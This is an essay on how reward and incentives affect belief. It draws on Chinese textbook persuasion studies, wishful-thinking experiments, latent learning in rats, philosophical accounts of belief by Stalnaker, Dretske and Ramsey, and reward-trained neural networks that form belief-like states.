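A government that wants young people to consider an argument can put it in a schoolbook, so it seldom has to fine them. Between 2004 and 2010 China introduced new high-school politics textbooks, and official documents stated that the curriculum should shape students' outlook. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured whether it did.

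They could do so because the provinces switched in different years. Within a province, students who entered high school in the year of the switch used the new books throughout. Those who had entered one year earlier kept the old books to the end, because their university entrance exam covered the old material. In spring 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Simply comparing users of the old and new books would have mixed up the effect of the books with those of age and home province, so they estimated

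attitude = year-group effect + province effect + β × (new books) + error,

where "new books" is 1 for students who used them and 0 for everyone else. Roughly speaking, β is the difference between neighbouring year groups in a province that switched, over and above the difference between the same year groups elsewhere.

Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestrained democracy and of free markets. These views matched what the new books taught. On these topics the shift was about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move an average student to between the 54th and 58th percentile of the old distribution.

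The researchers also calculated persuasion rates. Among people who would not otherwise have held a view, the persuasion rate is the proportion who hold it because of the message. The median across the questions was 8 per cent, and the rate was over 20 per cent for more than a quarter of them. Attitudes jumped with the first year group to use the new books, and there was almost no sign of a trend before that.

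Some of what the books taught was plain fact. The word "election" appears twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new ones were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads. This fact gives a student some reason to believe China is more democratic than she had thought, even though the ministry chose which facts she would learn.

A survey records only what students tick, however, and Chinese students spend years learning which answers earn marks. To address this, Cantoni and colleagues mostly used questions from existing social surveys, and students had never faced an exam question about how far they trusted the police. They also looked at how the answers were spread, because students reciting a new correct answer should have clustered on it. When asked to rate their trust in local government from 1 to 5, students most often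 answered 3, whichever textbooks they had used, but the proportion answering 4 was nearly 12 percentage points higher among users of the new books.

That rules out simple recitation better than it rules out politeness. A student who has learned to speak well of officials might add a point to whatever she would have said before, and the results would look much the same. The researchers reasoned that risk-averse students would be the most careful about what they said, but found that the books' effect on these students' answers was not significantly different from the effect on other students' answers. The new books urged students to consume "green", but their users were, if anything, slightly less inclined to put the environment first. A student trying to please could easily have given the answer the books favoured, although the books gave the environment less space than the other subjects.

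The results on behaviour are harder to interpret. Students who used the new textbooks were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, as one would expect if they had come to distrust markets. The survey found no detectable difference in how likely they were to vote, join political organisations or work with classmates from ethnic minorities. However, students have few opportunities for political activity, and their behaviour, like their beliefs, was self-reported.

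The survey had a low response rate, 18.6 per cent. In a follow-up the next year, 347 students who had not taken part filled in the questionnaire on paper. The estimates were in the same direction as before on 8 of the 12 groups of questions, including those about officials and markets, but were quite different for political activity and for views on how wisely ordinary people choose their leaders. The textbooks probably changed some beliefs, but the size of the change is uncertain, because part of the shift in the answers may reflect a change in what students thought it proper to say.

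The entrance exam gave students a reason to study the textbook, but it did not reward them for trusting officials. The politics paper counted for much less for students on the science track, yet on most topics their attitudes shifted about as much as other students' did. This suggests that once students had read the book, a bigger reward for knowing it did not make it much more persuasive.

### Dreading an electric shock

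Pascal's gambler, Proast's dissenter and the Chinese student all do something before their beliefs change. The stakes might also bias a belief without anyone deciding to act. This is wishful thinking, which is hard to identify in everyday life because a hopeful person may just have different evidence.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues tested for wishful thinking in five experiments with 1,714 people (*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, 2024). In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam were connected to a device that could give them an electric shock, set to a level each person rated between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand that one direction was dangerous. If the patch actually tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next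 few seconds. Their answers did not affect the chance of a shock, and they could win money for accuracy, so it was in their interest to report what they had seen.

Participants got 72.3 per cent of the safe patterns right and 68.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. The dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so a general tendency to see patches as tilting left could not explain the gap. The gap was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns. It was between 2 and 3 points for easier ones, too small to distinguish from chance.

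In three further experiments, the threat was losing money instead. People were less accurate on threatening patterns by about 17 points with the same kind of patch, 4 points when they had to combine eight patches in their heads, and 8.5 points when they judged whether most of the dots on a screen were red or blue. Across the four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1 per cent for harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones.

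The confidence ratings in the first experiment are evidence against the idea that people saw the patterns correctly and were merely reluctant to press the key that meant bad news. Participants gave these ratings under a payment rule that rewarded honesty. Those who had pressed the wrong key out of reluctance should have reported little confidence in their answers, which would have made the ratings less biased than the answers, but the two biases were about the same size. In the money experiments, the 81 per cent of participants who later identified correctly what had caused the losses still showed a gap of 8.3 points, so the gap does not seem to be due only to people thinking that they could prevent a loss by giving the right answer.

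Engelmann and colleagues had started from a model in which people trade comfort against accuracy. The amount of wishful thinking, *W*, is

*W* = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ).

Here *Z* is how bad the shock is, *q* is the chance of getting it after a dangerous pattern, σ is how much the person suffers from dread, and *M* is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is mentally to believe something against the evidence, and it rises as the evidence becomes clearer. On this model, a bigger prize should reduce wishful thinking and a worse threat should increase it.

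Clearer evidence did reduce it, but the prize and the size of the threat mattered much less than the model predicts. In the experiment with the largest effect, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 10 pence to £8 changed the gap only from 16.6 points to 17.0. People took longer over their answers and said they concentrated harder, so they had noticed the money. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made them more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which may have been chance.

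Paying for accuracy did help some people in the experiment with the dots. Participants had up to 40 seconds to answer, so they could count. Among those who sometimes counted, a £10 bonus produced less wishful thinking than a 5p one. Those who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed little bias. The bonus therefore worked no more directly than Alston's offer of money for a false belief, since it got people to count the dots and they based their beliefs on the count.

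The researchers' revised explanation is that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit that depends on how clear the evidence is. If so, self-deception would be closer to a reflex than to a calculation.

Fear of losing seems to produce more wishful thinking than hope of gaining. The fifth experiment, with 600 people, presented the same payments either as losses from a starting sum or as gains. People who stood to lose showed about 14 points of wishful thinking. Those who stood to gain showed a small bias the other way, and were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern would bring them nothing. Some of them may have been hedging, giving the pessimistic answer so that they would at least collect the accuracy bonus if it was right.

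Earlier laboratory studies had mostly used gains, which may be why their results were so mixed. One of them, *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (Vosgerau, 2010), attributed both optimism and pessimism about probabilities to people misreading their own arousal, but Laura de Molière and Adam Harris could not reproduce the effect in 2016.

Engelmann's team repeated the shock experiment with 50 people and found the effect again, but no independent team seems to have published a replication. The nearest recent check concerns a different set of experiments, in which David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger (2024) argued that people treat feeling better or worse than they expected as if it were information. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, reanalysed three of the five experiments with the participants originally excluded for inattention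 put back in, and the findings held. They could only partly reproduce the results of the fourth, and the data for the fifth were missing. Because they collected no new data, their work shows that the analysis is fairly robust, but not that the effect would appear in a new group of people.

### Where the reward acts

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder, and the child of a parent who has it runs a 50 per cent risk of inheriting it. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) found that people at risk tend to be optimistic about their chances and reluctant to take the genetic test. Engelmann and colleagues point out that such data cannot show whether the optimism is wishful, or whether a desire to avoid anxiety is behind it. But suppose that this desire is behind it, and that a woman whose father had the disease would be enormously relieved to believe she is healthy.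 The relief could affect her belief in several ways.

She might turn down the test. Relief is then an ordinary incentive that affects which evidence she chooses to have, and she bases her belief on the evidence she has left. A ministry that writes a textbook similarly chooses which evidence students see, for its own reasons.

Even with all the evidence in front of her, she might spend her evenings reading about families in which most of the children escaped. Here the incentive acts on her attention, as Proast's penalties were supposed to do. Directing attention need not lead people away from the truth, since the bonus for accuracy also acted on attention when it got people to count the dots.

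Or she might live as a healthy person would, paying into a pension and talking about her old age. If she does this in order to become hopeful, she is following Pascal's advice. The incentive acts on her conduct, and any change in her belief comes later, through repetition. Her belief may also change without her planning it. If she feels better each time she talks about retirement, the relief may reinforce the talk, as the host's delight reinforced his guest's cheerful forecasts, and the habit may in time affect what she expects.

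Then one morning her hand shakes, and she puts it down to coffee. She has noticed the tremor, but the relief affects how she interprets it, and she would sincerely say that she had judged it on its merits. She could decide to skip the test, read only hopeful stories or plan for old age, but she could not decide to misread the tremor, because she would first have to see it as a possible symptom. If her bias works like the one in the experiments, offering her a large sum to judge correctly would not help much unless it persuaded her to take the test.

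## Rats that learned a maze before any reward

A woman who avoids a genetic test and a student who reads a new textbook both form beliefs from the evidence they see, and reward affects those beliefs largely by changing what evidence they see. Early behaviourists thought reward played a much larger part in learning, at least in animals. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, psychologists at the University of California, published an experiment in which rats seemed to learn the layout of a maze while there was no food in it, and to use that knowledge as soon as they found some.

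The theory they were challenging goes back to Edward Thorndike, who studied how animals solve problems. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, gives Thorndike's law. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, any response that brings satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and the animal is more likely to repeat it there. Discomfort weakens the connection. If learning is no more than this, a rat that has mastered a maze has acquired only habits, such as turning left at a certain junction, and can't have knowledge of the maze that it fails to use.

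### Ten days without food

The maze had fourteen T-shaped junctions. At each one, one arm led onwards and the other was a dead end, and a turn into a dead end counted as an error. Hungry rats ran the maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end of every run. Another group never found any there and ate later, in their home cages. The third group found no food in the maze for the first ten days, then found it at the end of every run from day 11.

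The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never found any improved only a little, as the chart in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows. For ten days the switched group did about as badly as the rats that never found food. On day 12 the switched group's errors fell sharply, to the level of the rats that always found food or slightly below it.

On day 11 the rats found the food only after finishing the run, so day 12 was their first run with any reason to expect it, and they had eaten only one meal in the maze by then. The rats that always found food had also eaten one meal in the maze before their day 2 run, but their errors fell much less that day. If a meal works by strengthening the turns that led to it, one meal should have helped both groups about equally. The switched rats must have gained something from their ten unfed runs that their errors did not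 show. Hugh Blodgett, who had found the same kind of sudden drop in a smaller maze a year earlier, called this latent learning.

Before day 11, an observer could easily have thought these rats did not know the maze, because behaviour is evidence about belief and desire together. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, points out that someone free to choose both the belief and the desire can explain any behaviour. Perhaps an animal climbed a tree because it wanted food and thought the treetop was edible, or because it wanted warmth and thought there was a fire up there. Bennett would narrow the choice by considering what the animal has sensed, and by assuming that its basic desires stay fairly constant unless something observable, such as a large meal, changes them. The maze experiment meets both conditions. For ten days the two unfed groups had the same experience of the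 maze, and then the experimenters gave one of them an obvious reason to reach the end.

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, reported a neater version in 1940. Their rats explored a Y-shaped maze, with food in one arm and water in the other, when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The experimenters then made some rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the next run, the hungry rats tended to go to the food and the thirsty ones to the water. Both groups had received the same training, so it could not have given them different turning habits.

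### How the behaviourists replied

Even the rats that never found food improved a little, and this gave behaviourists a way to answer. Perhaps those rats were getting a reward after all, since every run ended with an experimenter lifting them out of the maze and returning them to a familiar cage. Clark Hull, Tolman's main rival, could build an explanation on this. In Hull's theory, as Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, summarises it, the chance of a response depends on drive, such as hunger, and on habit strength, which grows when the response leads to a reduction in drive. Hull later added a separate term for incentive, which depends on the size of the reward. In simplified form,

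*E* = *H* × *D* × *K*,

where *E* is the tendency to respond, *H* is habit strength, *D* is drive and *K* is incentive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mild reward of leaving the maze has given the correct turn at some junction a habit strength of 0.6 and the wrong turn 0.4, and that *D* stays at 1. With no food in the maze, *K* might be only 0.1. The two tendencies are then 0.06 and 0.04, and random variation from moment to moment will often make the wrong one stronger. Once the rat finds food, *K* rises to 1, the tendencies become 0.6 and 0.4, and the rat takes the correct turn far more often. Errors could therefore fall overnight in an animal that had learned only habits.

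Edwin Guthrie, another behaviourist, thought that an animal connects a movement with whatever stimuli accompany it, even without a reward. Tolman, in *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, objected that such conditioning would never explain latent learning, because the rats learn even though they do not make the correct responses very often.

Textbooks have usually presented these experiments as a simple defeat for behaviourism. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and disputed their recurring claims that the experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary for learning and that behavioural theories could not account for the results. Hull's formula supports the second objection. The experimental record was also mixed. In 1945 Reynolds failed to reproduce Blodgett's result, though his rats had run in mazes before. In 1946 Spence and Lippitt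 put thirsty rats in a Y-maze with water in one arm and food in the other. When they later made the rats hungry, the rats kept going to the arm with the water. Strong thirst may have kept them from learning where the food was.

In Hull's formula, the food on day 11 changes how the rat uses its existing habits but does very little to create them. This was an important concession. Both sides could now agree that a rat can learn more than it shows, and that a reward can lead it to use what it has learned. They still disagreed about whether the rat had learned facts about the maze or movements to make in it.

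Tolman's group tried to settle this with a plus-shaped maze. In one version, rats started from opposite ends and always found food in the same place, so they had to turn left on some runs and right on others. In another, the food moved so that the same turn was always correct. Tolman's rats learned the fixed place much faster, but other laboratories often found the opposite. Goodman explains that the result depends on factors such as how much of the room the rat can see and how long it has trained. Rats can learn both places and turns, relying mainly on the hippocampus for places and the dorsolateral striatum for turns.

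Mark Packard and James McGaugh showed in 1996 that a rat can have both a memory of where food is and a habit of turning a particular way at the same time. They trained rats to go from one end of a plus-maze to food in a particular arm, then tested them from the opposite end. After a week, most rats went to the place where the food had been. After another week of training, most made their usual turn instead, which took them to the wrong arm. But when the researchers temporarily numbed the striatum in these well-trained rats, the rats went to the right place again, which showed that they still remembered where the food had been even though habit had come to control their turns.

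Psychologists now often distinguish goal-directed from habitual action, and *Goals and Habits in the Brain* traces this research back to Tolman. A common test is to make the food unpleasant after training, such as by pairing it with sickness. A rat that presses a lever because it expects the food will then press less, even before it tastes the food again, whereas a rat that presses from habit will keep pressing. It is less certain how closely the rat's information resembles a map. Tolman reported in 1946 that rats could choose a short cut to the food when he blocked their usual path, but Kim, in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, points out that several later studies failed to replicate this. A rat could know which junctions lead onwards without knowing the direction of the food.

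### A map and a destination

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in the year Tolman and Honzik published their maze experiment, called the most basic kind of belief a map of neighbouring space by which we steer. He is better known for measuring people's beliefs by their bets, but he also thought that if a chicken avoids eating a certain sort of caterpillar because of bad experiences with them, we can say it believes they are poisonous. The belief is true if the caterpillars are poisonous, which is also when avoiding them is useful.

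Unlike a list of turns, a map can be used for more than one journey. The Y-maze rats could use the same information to reach food or water, depending on what they needed. A map does not determine where its user will go, and it stays the same when the destination changes.

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker turned this idea into a definition. On his definition, a creature believes that *P* if it is inclined to behave in ways that would generally get it what it wants, whatever that may be, if *P* and its other beliefs were true. Suppose a rat has learned by day 10 that the left arm of the fourth junction is a dead end. It may still wander into that arm, because it has no pressing reason to reach the end of the maze. But it is already disposed to turn right if it gets one, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

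The inclination has to be there whatever the believer wants, which also explains why paying someone to act as if a claim were true does not make her believe it. The woman who wants Alston's half-billion dollars sends her taxes to London as if the United States were a colony. This satisfies her desire for the money, but if the payments stopped, she would send her taxes to Washington. Someone who believed the country was a colony would think she owed them to London even if nobody paid her to send them there.

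Stalnaker saw that his definition was incomplete because it runs into Bennett's problem. A rat that turns left may want food and believe the food is on the left, but its behaviour fits equally well with wanting to avoid food and believing the food is on the right. So Stalnaker added a causal condition. What a belief is about depends partly on what the believer's internal state would vary with if everything were working normally. If the rat's state depends on where the food is, we have a reason to prefer the interpretation that it wants food and believes the food is on the left.

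It is still hard to say what the rat believes. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, considers a dog, Fido, who digs where he saw his master bury a meaty bone. We naturally explain this by saying Fido believes a bone is buried there. But Fido knows nothing about the anatomical function of bones, would take no interest in the collar bone of a blue whale, and cannot grasp the difference between a real bone and a convincing plastic one. We would hesitate to attribute beliefs about bones to a person who understood so little about them. Yet belief and desire explain the behaviour of higher animals much as they explain ours, so Stich thinks the question of whether animals have beliefs has no clear answer, however much we learn about them.

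Stalnaker's account makes this less troubling, because it treats a belief as a way of dividing up possible situations and does not require the believer to have our words or concepts. The rat's state separates situations in which the left arm leads onwards from those in which it doesn't, and "dead end" is our label for that difference. The account is harder to apply to people. "Two plus two is four" is true in every possible situation, and so is any difficult mathematical theorem, so on this account anyone who believes one believes the other. Stalnaker replied that someone who doubts the theorem is unsure what the sentence expresses. That is more plausible for someone reading an unfamiliar formula than for a mathematician who understands every symbol and still can't tell whether the theorem is true.

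### How reward puts an indicator to work

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that what a belief is about makes a difference to what an animal does, because of the way animals learn. There is a reason to doubt this. When a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word at a high pitch, the glass would have broken just the same if the word had meant something else. If beliefs are states of the brain, their electrical and chemical properties seem enough to move an animal's muscles, and what the beliefs are about may likewise make no difference.

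His account starts with indicators, which are internal states that reliably vary with some condition in the world. Imagine a rat with a brain state, *C*, that occurs when the door in front of it is lit and at no other time. *C* indicates light. This is already true before anyone rewards the rat for anything, just as the rings of a tree indicate its age without anyone counting them. In an earlier book Dretske had given a strict definition, on which a signal *r* carries the information that a condition *F* holds only if

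Pr(*F* | *r*) = 1,

given the background conditions. Tracks in snow can therefore indicate that a quail has passed, but only in a wood where no other bird, such as a pheasant, leaves the same tracks.

Now suppose there is food behind lit doors and nothing behind dark ones. The rat would do well to go forward when the door is lit and stay put when it isn't. To do that, it needs something inside it that occurs when the door is lit and switches on the movement. *C* is suitable because it indicates light.

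At first *C* doesn't make the rat go forward. The rat wanders through a lit door, finds food, and becomes a little more likely to go forward the next time *C* occurs. After enough runs, *C* reliably produces the movement when the rat is hungry. Other states also occur on some rewarded runs, perhaps including one that varies with the noise of a fan. Reinforcement doesn't give that state control of the movement, because going forward leads to food no more often when the fan is on than when it is off. *C* gains control because of what it indicates, which is Dretske's answer to the problem of the soprano.

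He distinguished between what triggers an event and what set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and switches on the boiler. The cold triggers this, but the strip switches on the boiler rather than opening the garage door because of how an electrician wired it. In the rat, the lit door triggers *C*, which leads to the movement, and the history of reward explains why *C* leads to that movement.

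Once reinforcement has recruited *C* in this way because it indicates light, *C* has the function of indicating light. It can have that function and still fail to perform it, just as a fuel gauge with a stuck needle still has the function of indicating how much fuel there is. If pressure on the rat's eye now sets off *C* in front of a dark door, *C* does not indicate light, but it still has the function of doing so. Dretske would say that the rat misrepresents the door as lit. On his view, a belief is a state of this kind, which has acquired its function through learning and guides movement together with a desire.

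Reward selects which indicator controls the rat's behaviour, but what that indicator indicates depends on the world. Suppose the experimenter moves the food behind the dark doors. After some unrewarded runs, *C* stops sending the rat forward and may come to hold it back, but it still indicates light. A bigger helping of food might speed up this change, but it wouldn't make *C* occur in front of dark doors. For *C* to carry information about where the food is, the experimenter has to arrange the food so that it goes with the light.

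In real learning, training also sharpens indicators. An animal rewarded for choosing one of two similar smells may learn to tell them apart when at first it couldn't, so reward can help to build an indicator as well as recruit one. But reward can't teach the animal to tell the smells apart unless they differ in some way that can affect its nose.

Latent learning poses a problem for the simplest version of Dretske's account. If a state acquires its function only when reward gives it control over behaviour, the rats on day 10 had information about the junctions but no beliefs about them, and then acquired a set of beliefs from one meal. That meal came after the last junction, so it could hardly have tested the state for each junction separately. A better explanation is that the rat's general ability to keep track of places had already proved useful for guiding movement, earlier in the rat's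 life or in the history of its species. Each new state produced by that ability would then have its function from the start, just as a fuel gauge has the function of indicating 37 litres even if the tank has never held exactly that amount.

### Mistakes and idle beliefs

False beliefs are easy to describe in a maze. If the experimenter blocks the correct arm of the fourth junction overnight, a rat that believes the arm is open will enter it and have to turn back. The case fits Stalnaker's definition because that route would have led the rat to the food if its belief had been true. In Dretske's terms, the rat is in a state whose function is to indicate that the arm is open, although the arm is closed.

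It is harder to say what a mistaken state was supposed to indicate. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, the magnets pull them up to the surface, where they die. We could say that the magnet has the function of indicating the direction of oxygen-free water and now fails to do so. But we could also say that its function is to indicate magnetic north, which it still does, and that the bacteria are in the wrong place. Dretske did not think that bacteria have beliefs, but the same choice arises for the rat. The function of *C* may be to indicate light or to indicate food. If a lit door has no food behind it, the rat is wrong only if *C*'s function is to indicate food.

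We can narrow the choice by seeing what else the rat can learn. A rat that recognises food by light, smell and sound might use all three to produce a common state that guides it. That state could not have the function of indicating light, because it also occurs in the dark when there is a smell of food. Bennett proposes a similar rule for attributing beliefs. We should credit an animal with the belief that *P* only if its behaviour occurs in a range of circumstances that we can't describe more simply without mentioning *P*. Bennett accepts, as Dennett does, that even this rule won't always give a single answer.

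Another difficulty for Dretske is that reward can favour false alarms. Suppose that one shadow in twenty is a hawk, and that being caught is far worse than running for cover needlessly. Natural selection and learning will then both favour an animal that runs from every shadow, although 19 in 20 of its alarms are false. Its alarm state does not reliably indicate a hawk, so Dretske cannot easily say that it represents one. Ruth Millikan, who also explains representation by function, thought that it could. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive, and the slap means danger even if there usually isn't any, because the occasions when there was danger explain why beavers do this. Another answer is that the animal has a credence of only 0.05 that the shadow is a hawk and acts sensibly on it, like the guest who carries an umbrella when she thinks it probably won't rain. The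 animal would run in either case, so to tell which answer is right, one would have to see whether it treats the shadow as a hawk when the costs are different.

Many human beliefs never guide any action. Someone may learn at school that Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC and never use the fact. Stalnaker can treat this belief like the rat's knowledge on day 10, because the person would give the right date if she wanted to win a quiz. Galen Strawson posed a more extreme case, a race of "Weather Watchers" who are rooted to the ground and keenly interested in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts and hopes, but they are by nature incapable of doing anything and have no dispositions to behave. If such beings are possible, belief does not require any disposition to act. A defender of Stalnaker could reply that the Watchers' beliefs still guide their inferences and expectations, so that a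 Watcher who saw black clouds would be surprised by a dry afternoon. That reply is reasonable, but it widens "steering" to cover thought as well as movement, and the definition loses some of its appeal.

Dretske's theory has to explain how an idle belief got its function, given that nobody ever rewarded a movement it caused. As with the fuel gauge, one possible answer is that the belief about Caesar gets its function from the concepts that make it up and the memory it uses, which have guided plenty of other behaviour. This extends the theory well beyond rats and lit doors, and no one has worked out in comparable detail how functions pass from simple learned states to whole thoughts about ancient history.

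### Information without a believer

Tracks in snow carry information about quail, but it isn't their function to indicate quail, and they don't guide anything the snow does. If a prankster makes the tracks with a stamp, he may deceive us, but the snow has made no mistake. A hunter who sees the tracks can form a true or false belief and turn left because of it.

A dictionary is more like a mind, because it can contain errors. But its function of recording what words mean comes from its editors and readers, and it has no desires for its entries to serve. A traveller may use its correct definition of "north", but only the traveller goes north. By the accounts of Ramsey, Stalnaker and Dretske, a dictionary believes none of the information it contains, even though it may hold far more about English than any speaker does.

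The thermostat is a closer case, since its metal strip controls a boiler because it indicates temperature. But an electrician who knew what the strip indicated gave it that control by wiring it to the boiler. Dretske thought that a believer's states must get their control through the believer's own learning. He applied the same requirement to the scarlet gilia, a wild flower that turns from red to white in midsummer, when the hummingbirds that prefer red flowers leave and the moths that prefer white ones remain. Some internal state of the plant tracks the season and changes the flower's colour. According to Dretske, natural selection explains why there are gilias built like this, but a particular plant's state doesn't get its control from anything it indicated during that plant's lifetime.

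The line is debatable. It implies that an entirely inborn fear of snakes involves no belief that snakes are dangerous, however intelligently the animal avoids them. Stalnaker's definition does not imply this, because it concerns what an animal is disposed to do, not how it acquired that disposition. Dretske's requirement makes more sense as an explanation of how what a state indicates can affect behaviour within an individual's lifetime than as a condition on every belief.

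### A network trained only to predict reward

Tolman's rats learned without food, but training by reward can also produce information that nobody explicitly asked for. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues found this with artificial neural networks in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*. They simulated two tasks that other researchers had given to mice. In both, a mouse smells an odour, and any drink comes between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. The drink always comes in one task, but in the other it fails to come on 10 per cent of trials, and the mouse gets no signal of which trials these are.

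While it waits in the second task, the mouse cannot observe whether a drink is on its way. The best it can do is to work out the probability. Suppose that when drinks come, half of them arrive within two seconds. If two seconds have passed with no drink, the probability that one is still coming is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82,

and it falls to zero once 2.8 seconds have gone by. Hennig and colleagues use "belief" for a set of probabilities like this one, covering each possible hidden state of the task. This is close to credence, and says nothing about desire or action.

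They did not train their networks to calculate these probabilities. A network received a stream of signals (odour, reward or nothing) and had to estimate its future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the training procedure computed the error

δ = *r* + γ*V*′ − *V*,

where *r* is the reward just received, *V* is the estimate before the step, *V*′ is the estimate after it, and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. It then adjusted the network's connections to make such errors smaller. The networks were recurrent, meaning that their activity at one moment fed into the next, so they could retain traces of earlier signals.

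After training, the networks' errors resembled the activity of dopamine neurons in the mice. In the task where the drink always came, a late drink caused a smaller response than an early one, because the mouse grew more certain as it waited that the drink was about to arrive. In the task where the drink sometimes didn't come, a late drink caused a larger response, because by then the mouse had reason to think it wasn't coming.

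To look for the probabilities inside the networks, the researchers computed the correct ones separately and checked how well a weighted sum of each network's 50 units could reproduce them on new trials. On average, the weighted sum accounted for 61 per cent of their variation in the first task and 67 per cent in the second. The networks had developed states that varied with the hidden condition, although training had corrected only their predictions of reward.

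Predicting reward well did not guarantee this resemblance, since smaller networks could estimate future reward about as accurately while their activity resembled the probabilities less. Some networks with random, untrained connections also contained part of the information, but only trained networks had activity that changed over time in a way that resembled the probabilities. Being able to read information out of a network does not show that the network uses it. Here the estimate of reward did depend on the activity the researchers read, so the network probably used some of the information. But the estimate guided no action, because nothing the network did could affect whether a reward came, and the network had no desires for the information to serve. "Belief-like" is a fair description of these states, but "belief" would be too strong by Stalnaker's or Dretske's definition.

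The networks came to track the hidden condition because the reward depended on it. If an experimenter had given drinks according to his mood, the same training would have favoured states that varied with his mood. Similarly, the guest whose host makes a fuss of her whenever she forecasts sunshine could get better at predicting his delight by learning about him, without learning anything about the weather.

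## Bets and pretence as evidence of belief

Even if a belief is information that guides what someone does, an observer may not be able to learn what a person believes just by watching her, because what she does also depends on what she wants. In the philosopher Hugh Mellor's example, believing that the pub is open will take you there only if you want a drink.

### The circle of belief and desire

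Some mid-twentieth-century philosophers hoped to define belief by behaviour. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle treated believing something as a disposition. On a crude version of this view, to believe that the pub is open is to be disposed to go there. The earlier example of the guest with the umbrella shows what is wrong with this version. The obvious repair is to say that the believer is disposed to go there if he wants a drink.

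But his other beliefs and desires matter too, as the guest's did, and "wants a drink" also needs a definition. A man who wants a drink will walk past the nearest pub if he thinks it is shut, so wanting a drink is a disposition to do what he *believes* will get him one. The definitions of belief and desire now refer to each other. Chisholm raised this kind of objection, and Geach (1957), in *Mental Acts, Their Content and their Object*, made a similar one against Ryle.

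Functionalists escape the circle by defining belief and desire together, as states that jointly cause behaviour. A behaviourist could copy them and define all of a person's attitudes at once by her whole pattern of actual and possible behaviour. That would work only if each pattern of behaviour fitted just one set of attitudes.

### People who never show pain

Pretence is an obvious threat to this idea. The woman who wants Alston's half-billion dollars acts like a believer only while the payments last, so a behaviourist can reply that her dispositions still differ from a believer's. *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965) makes this reply harder by imagining people who never stop pretending, though its example concerns pain.

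Putnam's "super-spartans" feel pain and dislike it, but their moral code forbids them to show it. They never wince or scream, and if they mention an agonising pain, they use a pleasant voice. A behaviourist might point out that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and committed to the code. He also imagines "X-worlders", who won't even admit to being in pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may think that he can't bear another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. If this story is consistent, "he is in pain" implies nothing about what a person does, or even about what he would normally do.

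Putnam argues that pain causes behaviour, and that a cause does not consist of its effects. Doctors could recognise polio by its symptoms before they discovered the virus. Afterwards they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. "Polio" had always meant the disease that normally produced those symptoms, so a patient could have the symptoms without the disease.

Putnam argues that there could be evidence besides behaviour that an X-worlder feels pain, although a behaviourist may object that nobody could ever test this. Suppose scientists detect waves coming from human brains, and a simple code turns them into the person's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turns an X-worlder's waves into coherent complaints about pain, the best explanation is that he is in pain. The scientists might later find a second kind of wave that decodes as laughter at the gullible Earthlings,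 and they would then have to reconsider. Until they find such a wave, Putnam says, they have no reason to suppose a hidden difference. Astronomers reason similarly when they infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium there to check.

Belief is only partly like pain. An X-worlder's pain hurts whatever he does about it, but a state that made no difference to someone's conduct, reasoning or expectations would hardly be a belief. X-worlders also keep a disposition to show pain, since one who lost faith in the code would presumably start to wince. But losing faith in the code is a change of belief, so the behaviourist's account is circular again. Putnam's argument does carry over to belief in one respect, since almost any conduct is compatible with a given belief if the person's desires are unusual enough.

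### Measuring credence by bets

Frank Ramsey, who called belief a map by which we steer, accepted that conduct reflects belief and desire together. In "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926, he tried to separate them by measuring both. One of his examples is a walker at a crossroads who thinks he knows which road is right. He sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of the road, the less far he will go out of his way. Let *r* be the value to him of ending up in the right place, *w* the value of ending up in the wrong place, and *f* the cost of the longest detour he would make to ask. At that distance, asking and not asking are equally good, so

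*r* − *f* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*,

where *p* is his credence that he is on the right road. It follows that

*p* = 1 − *f* / (*r* − *w*).

If being in the right place is worth 10 units more to him than being in the wrong one, and he would give up at most 2 units to make a detour, his credence is 0.8.

To use this formula, an observer needs to know how much the walker values each result. Money is a poor measure of this, because an extra pound usually matters less to someone who is already rich, and some people enjoy betting. Ramsey therefore needed a way to infer these values from choices too.

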